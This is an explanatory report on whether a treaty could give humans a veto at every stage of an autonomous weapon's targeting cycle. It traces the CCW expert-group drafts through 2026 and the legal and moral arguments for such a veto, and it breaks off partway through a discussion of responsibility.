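# Whether a treaty can require a human veto over every stage of an autonomous weapon's attack, and what the override would have to guarantee

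## The targeting cycle and the points at which a person could stop an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and they disagree about how much control people must keep. One strict answer is a binding rule that gives a person a veto, the power to stop the attack, at every stage, but no treaty contains such a rule. In November 2026, as Anews reported, states agreed to spend two more years on an instrument but have not settled whether it will be legally binding.

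### What makes a weapon autonomous

The campaign group Article 36, in *Target profiles* (2020), divides the mechanism into three parts. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, software analyses it, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions. This all happens inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no person takes part.

Those conditions make up a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the profile for a type of military vehicle might combine shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction. Once a person activates the weapon, whatever matches the profile triggers the strike, so the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon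 will hit, where or when. A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE), which drafts elements of a possible instrument, provisionally agreed that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about targets and force. The drone can even fly its own route without becoming an autonomous weapon, because the ICRC counts only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. It excludes navigation and locking on to a target that a person has already picked.

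Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition. The American programme Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and the Israeli system Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets, but neither applies force. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, draws the line at the human decision between such a system's output and any physical attack, though he adds that some systems may reduce that decision to mere confirmation.

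Existing law already binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three basic rules on attacks:

- Distinction: a party may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: a party may not launch an attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage it anticipates.
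- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

### Two weapons, two situations

The older case is the radar-guided gun that a warship carries to destroy incoming missiles. The crew switches it to automatic when they expect an attack. The best-known example, the US Navy's Phalanx, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. A crew member supervises and can suspend or cancel the attack. The targets are military by nature and civilians are mostly absent, so the main risk is that the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

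A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator might load a profile for enemy vehicles, mark out a search area, set a time limit and launch, leaving the munition to find an individual vehicle that fits the profile. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a Russian munition of 2025, the V2U, that reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets with no operator involved. Vehicles are harder to profile than radars or missiles because a lorry becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose, which can change between launch and strike. The ICRC considers a generalised profile ill-suited to judging whether such an object is a military objective.

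The ICRC says armed forces already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield, mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Experts cited in August by Al-Monitor (2026) said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

### Planning comes first

Armed forces choose targets through a series of decisions. Sari describes a pool of candidates that staff narrow by applying one filter after another. In NATO operations, the alliance's governing council first decides which sets of targets may enter the process. Analysts then locate and describe candidates, and reviewers check whether each is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) allow an attack. Some candidates end up on a no-strike list.

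This preparation is especially important for an autonomous weapon because activation may be the last time a person acts. Besides choosing the profile, planners can limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The GGE's text of December 2025 lists all four limits. Refusing to activate the weapon is also a veto, and it is dependable because it needs no radio link.

### The six steps

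The targeting cycle follows planning and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American forces also call it the kill chain. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) sets out the steps in the latest public edition of its joint targeting doctrine. The department approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the revision, and their report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes it as envisaging systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

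In the **find** step, sensors detect something that might be a target, and staff decide whether to pursue it, discard it or keep looking. A machine can do most of this, for example when a ship's radar searches the sky or a munition's camera scans the ground. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, expects agents built on large language models to go further by redirecting sensors when data is poor, reconciling conflicting reports and flagging likely threats that no analyst has marked. She notes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with this. A veto at this step removes a detected object from consideration before anyone aims at it, but does not affect objects that the software overlooked or filtered out. To control those omissions, a person would have to approve where the system looks and what it ignores, which would involve a great many small decisions.

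**Fix.** The force identifies and locates the object, and estimates how long it will remain open to attack. A machine does this by comparing sensor readings with the target profile. In air defence, *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, an extract from a commercial handbook published by The Lightning Press, treats this step mainly as identifying the contact. A person can use a veto here to reject the identification, for example when the officer recognises an airliner, or when the munition's operator sees that the software has matched a milk lorry to the profile of an army truck.

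**Track.** Sensors follow the object. Tracking begins once there is a definite fix and continues through the later steps until the force knows what the attack has achieved. If the sensors lose the object, the force has to go back to the fix step, and perhaps to the find step. A veto at this point would have to order the weapon to drop the track and also bar it from returning to the object, because a weapon that is still searching can pick up the same object a minute later.

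**Target** is the decision step. Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate the damage to the surroundings and choose a weapon, and someone approves the attack. A veto at this step means withholding that approval. With an autonomous weapon, nobody decides whether to attack the particular object; a match with the target profile replaces that decision. Diplomats use the verb "select" for roughly this moment, but Sari objects that selection is spread across the whole process, from the choice of a category to the final identification. On his account, a treaty clause about control over "selection" would not identify a single moment.

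**Engage.** The commander's order reaches the weapon, and the weapon strikes. American doctrine requires identification to continue throughout the engagement in case circumstances change, which assumes that someone can still call off the attack. A veto at this stage means holding fire or breaking off. A gun can stop firing, though shells already fired will keep going, and a diving munition can pull out if it was built to.

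**Assess.** The force checks the result and may authorise a second attack after a confirmed miss. Phalanx makes this check itself. A veto at this stage can only prevent further shots, so it is useful for a gun that keeps firing but not for a munition that has already exploded, unless the operator launched several.

Under the doctrine, the steps can repeat or run in parallel. A single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the find and fix steps almost simultaneously, with a much shorter approval process afterwards. An autonomous weapon compresses the steps further. Anyone drafting a rule about "every stage" must therefore define a stage, and engineers may have to build a stopping point into software that would otherwise run without pausing.

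### Approval gates, aborts and the loop

A veto can be an approval gate, where the weapon waits for a person's approval before proceeding, or an abort, where it proceeds unless a person stops it. If nobody responds, whether because the operator is busy, asleep or dead or because the enemy is jamming the radio, an approval gate prevents the attack. An abort lets it go ahead, unless the designers have programmed the weapon to stop when it loses contact.

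Much of the public debate uses another vocabulary, that of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches it to the categories of American policy:

| Position of the person | American category | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual target or specific group of targets that the weapon then attacks |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Monitors the weapon and can halt an attack |
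| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon, after which it needs no further intervention |

The match in the table is only approximate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines these categories, classes supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, so a weapon can be autonomous even if someone can switch it off. Having a person "in the loop" also doesn't guarantee that an attack can be stopped after launch. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target that a person selected, and that person may have no way to call the missile back. Such a missile has an approval gate but no abort, while the ship's gun in automatic mode has an abort but no approval gate for each target.

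Under the directive, a person can also approve a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the original approval still covers a search for them one by one. In 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive.

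The same hardware can belong in different rows of the table. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision on whether to attack. This approval step comes from software settings and standing procedure, so an army could remove it without building a new weapon.

### What "a veto over every stage" could mean

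The phrase has at least three readings, and each requires something different of the crew and the operator. The table compares them with the minimum, in which a person controls only activation.

| Rule | Ship's air-defence gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Approve activation only | An officer switches on automatic mode | The operator sets profile, area and time limit, then launches |
| Approve each attack | An officer approves fire on each incoming missile | The operator looks at each vehicle found and approves the dive |
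| Be able to abort at any moment | The gun fires unless an officer stops it, and an officer can stop it between bursts | The munition dives unless the operator calls it off, which takes a working link for the whole flight |
| Approve every step | An officer confirms the contact, its identity, the track, the attack and any further burst | The operator confirms each candidate, its identity, the track and the dive |

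Requiring a person to approve every step is the most literal reading of the veto, but it is also the slowest, and a crew defending against missiles may not have time for it. Requiring approval only for the attack makes human control depend on a single decision, which the operator may base on information assembled by machines. A continuous abort option lets a person intervene at any stage but does not require anyone to monitor the attack. Drafters could also require both approval before the attack and the ability to abort it until impact.

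A bill in the US Congress, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), blurs these options together. It would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", supervision alone might satisfy it. The bill exempts missile defence. Existing Pentagon policy treats the two example weapons differently. A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed missile attacks needs no special high-level review, but a munition that picks out vehicles for itself needs senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding.

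An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A treaty requiring a person to approve each target would therefore amount to a ban on operating weapons autonomously. If the treaty instead required that a person be able to abort an attack, autonomous weapons would remain lawful, and the treaty would regulate how people supervise them.

Lawyers also disagree about which moments matter most. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, and that the user must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before then. Sari answers that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object the weapon will hit, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object. In his view, some checking must happen after launch, but he allows that the machine could do part of it.

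## What a treaty can require, and the text negotiated up to November 2026

States can require a human veto by treaty, because no rule of international law stops them from agreeing that a person must be able to halt an attack. They can regulate a weapon's design as well as its use, and one CCW protocol already requires self-destruct mechanisms in certain mines.

However, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state that stays out has only its existing duties under IHL. It could build and use a munition that accepts no commands after launch, provided that each attack complied with those duties, and it could sell that munition to other states outside the treaty. Treaty rules can become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, if states widely follow them and regard them as law. Even then, a state that has objected from the start can usually claim an exemption.

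### Consensus and the ways around it

The CCW puts its rules on particular weapons in protocols, so a rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a new protocol. The parties would have to adopt it by consensus. Each state would then decide separately whether to join, and could decline even if it had not blocked the protocol's adoption.

Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. Any deal was therefore likely to be limited to the little that all parties could accept, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The rule also covers procedure. In November 2023, after Russia objected to the participation of observers, the parties held their whole annual meeting in informal mode and negotiated the outcome document behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting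 parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

Most parties to the CCW now want negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 such parties in August 2026, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 by early September. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. But CCW conferences also work by consensus, so the states that object could attend and block a protocol.

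Willing states could instead negotiate a separate treaty among themselves, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. States outside the group could not block the text, and the drafters could make the veto as strict as they liked. The UN General Assembly is another route because it decides by vote. Its resolutions on weapons are not binding, but it can convene negotiations, or adopt a treaty text and open it for signature. Either way, the states that oppose a binding rule, including Russia and the United States, would probably not join.

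### The draft of December 2025

The text under discussion began in 2024 as a paper by the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He told the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had to formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

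The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS text covers the human role in the third of its five boxes. Paragraph 6 of that box contains the general requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. Paragraph 7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure this, two of which come close to a veto.

Under paragraph 7D, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" lets a state choose a mechanism that involves no person at all. A loitering munition that destroys itself after 40 minutes would satisfy the paragraph even if its operator could not call it off as it dived at the wrong lorry. A ship's gun would satisfy it because the crew can switch off automatic mode. The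 draft does not define "timely", and it does not require anyone to approve individual targets.

Under paragraph 7C, a system should not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters, the limits that people set before launch, without human intervention. This includes changes made through machine learning during the mission. A munition sent to search one valley for armoured vehicles could not extend its search to the next valley by itself, but nobody would need to be able to stop it while it stayed in the first.

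Paragraph 7B allows a less obvious form of veto by including the number of engagements among the limits that states can place on an operation. If a weapon may make only three attacks before someone reauthorises it, that person approves or refuses attacks three at a time.

### The July draft and the chair's new wording

In den Bosch turned the rolling text into a draft final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates to 7 July 2026. Paragraph 36 now covered human judgement and control and listed four practical measures. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for that level of detail to be kept. The July draft also included a disclaimer, as Norway's delegate later described it, that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct human control.

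The disclaimer left open whether a person who is not constantly controlling a weapon must still be able to stop it. States argued about this at the GGE's final session, which began on 31 August. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) come from speech-recognition software and are not official UN records, so the delegates' positions are more certain than their exact words.

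The chair had offered new language that spread the subject over paragraphs 35 to 38. Under his paragraph 36, people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with IHL. Norway and Pakistan objected that a judgement made before activation could then be enough. Pakistan's delegate added that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making that judgement in good faith, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. On that reading, the only veto left is refusing to activate the weapon. Israel found even paragraph 36 too strict, because it might require a human determination for each use.

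### Ireland's wording and Norway's amendment

Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the system. Of the wording debated that week, this came closest to requiring a continuous power to abort. Singapore and Finland both quoted the phrase and contested it.

Singapore took Ireland's proposal to imply constant human control, which it considered unworkable. Finland thought states might read the proposal as a duty to let an operator intervene at any point, and offered to accept it without the reference to the whole operation. That reference mattered most for a veto, because without it a person could give effect to a judgement just by setting a time limit before launch. Panama, Colombia and Pakistan supported Ireland, and Denmark called the proposal promising.

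Norway proposed an amendment to preserve the idea. It stated that control and human judgement do not imply constant direct human control, and that people may exercise control directly or indirectly and at different stages of the system's life cycle. Whatever form control took, people would have to make the judgements needed to determine that the system's use complied with IHL in the circumstances. They would also have to remain able to act on those judgements, including when changing circumstances required them to reassess.

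Norway's delegate explained the last part in reply to Singapore. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, the delegate said, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. The delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

Suppose a munition is searching for army lorries when a column of refugees enters the area. If the law required the operator to reassess the attack, Norway's amendment would have required some way to act on the new judgement, such as an abort signal. A ship's gun destroys a missile within seconds, which leaves little time to reassess, so the officer's decision to switch the gun on might have been enough. The amendment would therefore have required a way to abort only where the law required a reassessment. States would still have had to agree on when the law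 requires a reassessment, and whether an operator who has lost sight of the area must make one.

Pakistan's delegate said the remaining disagreement came from the meaning of "giving effect". The United States had suggested that people could give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. The delegate argued that if this required only care and diligence, a careful commander would meet the obligation whatever the system could do. Capacity is an ability to act, which depends on whether the weapon provides it.

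### The reversed word order and the list of measures

The chair also suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had objected that the older phrase, read as a single concept, could imply ongoing human control over the system's operation. Britain supported the change because it regards human control as only one part of a wider set of controls. Pakistan replied that if "human" qualifies only judgement, readers may conclude that a machine can exercise the control. Norway was also sceptical, but was willing to accept the new order if the rest of the package preserved what Norway meant by human control.

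The new order alone neither creates nor removes a veto, but it weakens the argument that the phrase already implies one. A state that wants an abort now has more reason to ask for it explicitly in the text.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures, by then in paragraph 38, were obligations. The ICRC considered them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. Israel considered them tools that states may use where appropriate, and said that South Korea and the United States shared this understanding. The chair had meanwhile deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore the limit.

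China had reservations about two measures that bear on an override. It feared that the clause on mission parameters could lead to constant human control of the whole process. On deactivation, it proposed that developers incorporate "appropriate" deactivation and self-destruct capabilities "as needed", which would have let each state decide whether to include them at all.

### What survived in the adopted report

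On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that removed the July draft's paragraph 34, on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand were among those that regretted the removal. In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Norway's delegate called the result a razor-thin landing zone.

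The deletion shifted the numbering, so the drafts are easy to confuse. The clause on mission parameters was 7C in December, 38(c) in the chair's suggestions, 37(d) on 3 September and 36(d) on 4 September.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday; the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The table tracks the clauses most relevant to a veto.

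| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Position at or near adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control, appropriate to the context | The requirement remains, as control and human judgement |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Still in the text hours before adoption, as paragraph 36(d) |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Absent from the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists |
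| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References gone |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Reference gone |

The entry on deactivation does not establish that the clause survived in its December form. When In den Bosch presented the adopted report, he referred only to "relevant measures" for exercising control and human judgement. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a duty to ensure that a weapon can be stopped throughout its operation.

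Removing the references to design and development matters more for an override than for most other safeguards. An officer can shorten a mission or shrink a search area on the day of the attack, but cannot add a radio receiver to a munition that lacks one. A rule confined to use could still forbid launching such a munition, but it would affect the manufacturer only indirectly, by limiting what armies could do with the product.

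The final text also dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that were in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the report to certain states, including Russia and the United States. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the text still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That understanding gives an operator some basis for deciding whether to intervene, but not the means to do so.

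The accounts differ slightly on the legal standard. Human Rights Watch reports that the text narrowed from all international law to IHL alone. But in den Bosch described compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can cover more than IHL.

Before the text was adopted, the chair recorded an understanding that its characterisation excludes cases in which personnel have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets, a distinction close to the one in the American directive. A veto in an instrument with this scope would therefore not apply to "fire and forget" missiles.

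At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, Türkiye put on record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that accepting the text did not amount to recognising settled customary law. The statement does not bind other governments, but it makes it harder for them to argue later that the 2026 report already contains a veto at every stage.

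### The votes in New York and the mandate of November 2026

The UN General Assembly had been pressing the CCW to move faster. In resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, it called on the convention's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. The ICRC, in a statement reported by Anews, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states are not parties and have no part in its consensus.

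The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and said each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but Texas Public Radio reports that they did not succeed.

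According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that some delegations rejected the verb "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop" as a compromise. Other reports give the word as "elaborate". The change let states begin work on an instrument without committing themselves to a treaty.

Even so, the new mandate goes beyond the old one, which until 2026 allowed the experts only to formulate elements of an instrument. They now have until 2028 to develop the instrument itself, and they may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a legally binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

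The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will contain an abort, an approval gate or only limits set before launch. Ireland and Norway can propose their wording again, and Singapore, Finland and Israel can oppose it again. If the experts recommend a binding protocol, the CCW's parties, which include Russia and the United States, will still have to adopt it by consensus.

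## The case for a binding human veto throughout an attack

Supporters of a strong human role tend to want control that lasts until impact, so that someone can still stop the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or civilians arrive. Hardly anyone asks for a treaty that requires a person to approve every step of the targeting cycle. Supporters make four arguments, based on law, morality, responsibility and escalation, which do not all support the same kind of veto.

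### Who asks for what

The most demanding standard comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics founded in 2009. Its chair, Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, holds that a commander or operator should:

- have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as the status of the target;
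- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm;
- have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

Only the last of these is a veto in the ordinary sense, and a person needs the others to use it sensibly. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) also ranks the ways people and software can share the work.

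| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target and starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
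| 5 | Software selects the target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Sharkey therefore rejects both an approval gate and a time-limited abort if software has picked the target. He expects people to accept what a computer suggests, especially when they are in a hurry. A ship's gun in automatic mode would fail his test even with an officer watching, as would a loitering munition that hunts for lorries by itself. In effect, his standard bans autonomous weapons and requires an abort for the weapons that remain.

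The Geneva Academy asks for less in a briefing on human rights law. It calls for "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, but accepts control that is only frequent and periodic. It is stricter about force outside combat, where it wants a person to take part in every use.

Campaign groups mostly use the term "meaningful human control", which means human involvement substantial enough to direct and limit the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with making the idea central to the debate. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over each individual attack, a larger unit than a step in the targeting cycle.

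In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep in the draft both the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon and the rule that only a human can change its targets or mission. At an earlier meeting, it had also asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and on systems that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for rules on meaningful human control and the same ban on systems that target people. In a final appeal before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. None of these appeals calls for separate approvals as the weapon detects, identifies and tracks an object.

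The Holy See, which takes part in the UN talks, wants a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2025 it told a UN meeting in New York that decisions over life and death "must not be surrendered to machines" (Holy See, 2025). It repeated its call for a moratorium in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). In his first encyclical, published in May, Pope Leo XIV wrote that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). That wording concerns the decision to attack and would not require a person to supervise the search before it.

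Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. In the same debate, Sri Lanka's delegate went further and, according to the United Nations transcript, opposed any reference to "indirect" control because it would let machines attack without active supervision in real time. The delegate also acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed a compromise. Ecuador's delegate said that a human evaluation before use could not be enough by itself.

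### The duty to cancel an attack

Supporters of a veto find their legal argument in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Besides constant care for civilians, the article demands that attackers cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but customary law contains a similar duty. In the ICRC's formulation, each party must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. The argument runs as follows:

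1. People conducting an attack must call it off if they learn that it would be unlawful.
2. An autonomous weapon may strike long after the last human decision, when the situation has changed.
3. Nobody can call off the attack without some way of learning about the change and some way of reaching the weapon.
4. Anyone who uses such a weapon must therefore keep a person able to watch it and stop it until it strikes.

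The history of the protocol lends this some support. Sari cites a 1973 commentary on the draft, which explains that people who launch an attack have separate duties from the planners because earlier observations may have been partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. It also extends responsibility for precautions to even a single soldier with any discretion in how to carry out the attack. On that view, an operator with an abort button has her own duties, whatever the planners decided.

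The ICRC similarly says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues once the attack is under way. It concludes that designers must enable users to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene, and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC wants it to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

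But a duty to cancel an attack does not automatically include a duty to buy weapons that allow cancellation. A gun crew cannot recall a shell. Older versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile could fly for an hour or more with no means of recall, and armed forces did not treat them as unlawful for that reason. Finland's delegate said in September that every weapon has a point of no return. Article 57 binds people while they can still act, so supporters of the veto need another reason why the ability to act must last until impact.

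Gun crews and missile planners choose a particular place or object before they fire, whereas an operator who launches an autonomous munition approves only a target profile, an area and a time limit. If Sari is right that the duty to verify concerns the actual object, an important part of the checking can happen only once the munition has found something. The ability to abort gives a person a chance to check the object at that point, as missile planners do before launch, although Sari allows that the machine might do part of the checking.

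The ICRC offers another reason, based on the choice of weapon. Article 57 requires feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack as well as in carrying it out. If an army has two suitable munitions and only one accepts an abort signal, the law may in some circumstances require it to use that one. The army also cannot excuse a missing precaution by citing the speed of its autonomous weapon if a slower weapon would have allowed someone to intervene. This reasoning supports requiring an abort function only where the army has a workable alternative. An army whose munitions all lack a radio link could still argue that it had taken every feasible precaution.

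Existing law already obliges an attacker to stop an unlawful attack when it can, so much depends on what is feasible. According to the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, a summary of the rules, the meaning of "feasible" remains controversial, and what is feasible may depend on how urgently a target must be destroyed. In September the United States proposed a clause on measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", and its delegate added that such intervention is sometimes not feasible. A treaty veto would also oblige the attacker to make sure beforehand that it can stop the attack.

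An ability to abort would also achieve little if nobody were monitoring the attack. The duty to cancel arises when a problem "becomes apparent", and an operator without information about the target area would notice very little. The ICRC says attackers must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. For the abort to work, a treaty would have to include a duty to monitor, which is close to Sharkey's condition that the operator be aware of the area.

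Sharkey objects on legal grounds to relying on an abort at all. IHL presumes that people are civilians in case of doubt, and has a similar presumption for objects normally used by civilians. An operator who cannot tell whether a lorry is carrying soldiers or farm workers should therefore hold fire. If she can only abort the attack, the munition dives while she hesitates, but if it needs her approval, the people in the lorry are protected until she gives it. The objection is much weaker for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, because a missile is never a civilian object and the only doubt is whether the contact is a missile.

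### What a machine cannot grasp about killing

The moral argument does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped to found ICRAC, set out an influential version in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human being has determined, in each case, that the killing is legitimate. His reasoning and that of others who share the view come down to this:

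1. Killing is justifiable only if someone who understands what it means to take a life has considered the reasons for it.
2. A machine can match sensor readings to a target profile, but it has no such understanding.
3. If the machine selects the target and no person reviews the choice, nobody has considered that killing.
4. A person must therefore decide on every attack that may kill.

The pope reaches the same conclusion. He says moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person", as quoted in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) also opposes autonomous weapons on grounds that would hold even if the weapons obeyed the rules of war better than people do.

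Obedience to the rules does not include mercy. George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he had a clear chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. The man was a lawful target, and a weapon with a target profile for enemy soldiers would have attacked him.

If killing required individual consideration, as this argument holds, most artillery fire would be wrong. A gun crew that shells a trench does not consider each man in it and usually cannot see any of them. Supporters can reply that someone at least judged that killing the people in that trench at that time was justified. But a commander who sends a munition over a small area for ten minutes, knowing who is there, could claim to have made the same kind of judgement. The two cases then differ in degree, and a treaty could address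 the difference by limiting area and duration without giving anyone a veto after launch.

The moral argument also applies to fewer weapons than its wording suggests. It doesn't apply to a ship's gun that destroys an unmanned missile, because nobody is killed. Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC all want a ban on weapons that target people directly, so a veto would not satisfy them. That leaves weapons aimed at objects with people inside or nearby, such as the munition that searches for army lorries. For these, the moral argument supports an approval gate rather than an abort. With only an abort, the munition could dive while its operator is looking at another screen and kill people without anyone having thought about them or decided to kill them.

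### Responsibility when nobody chose the target

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow, another founder of ICRAC, considered three candidates and rejected each:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
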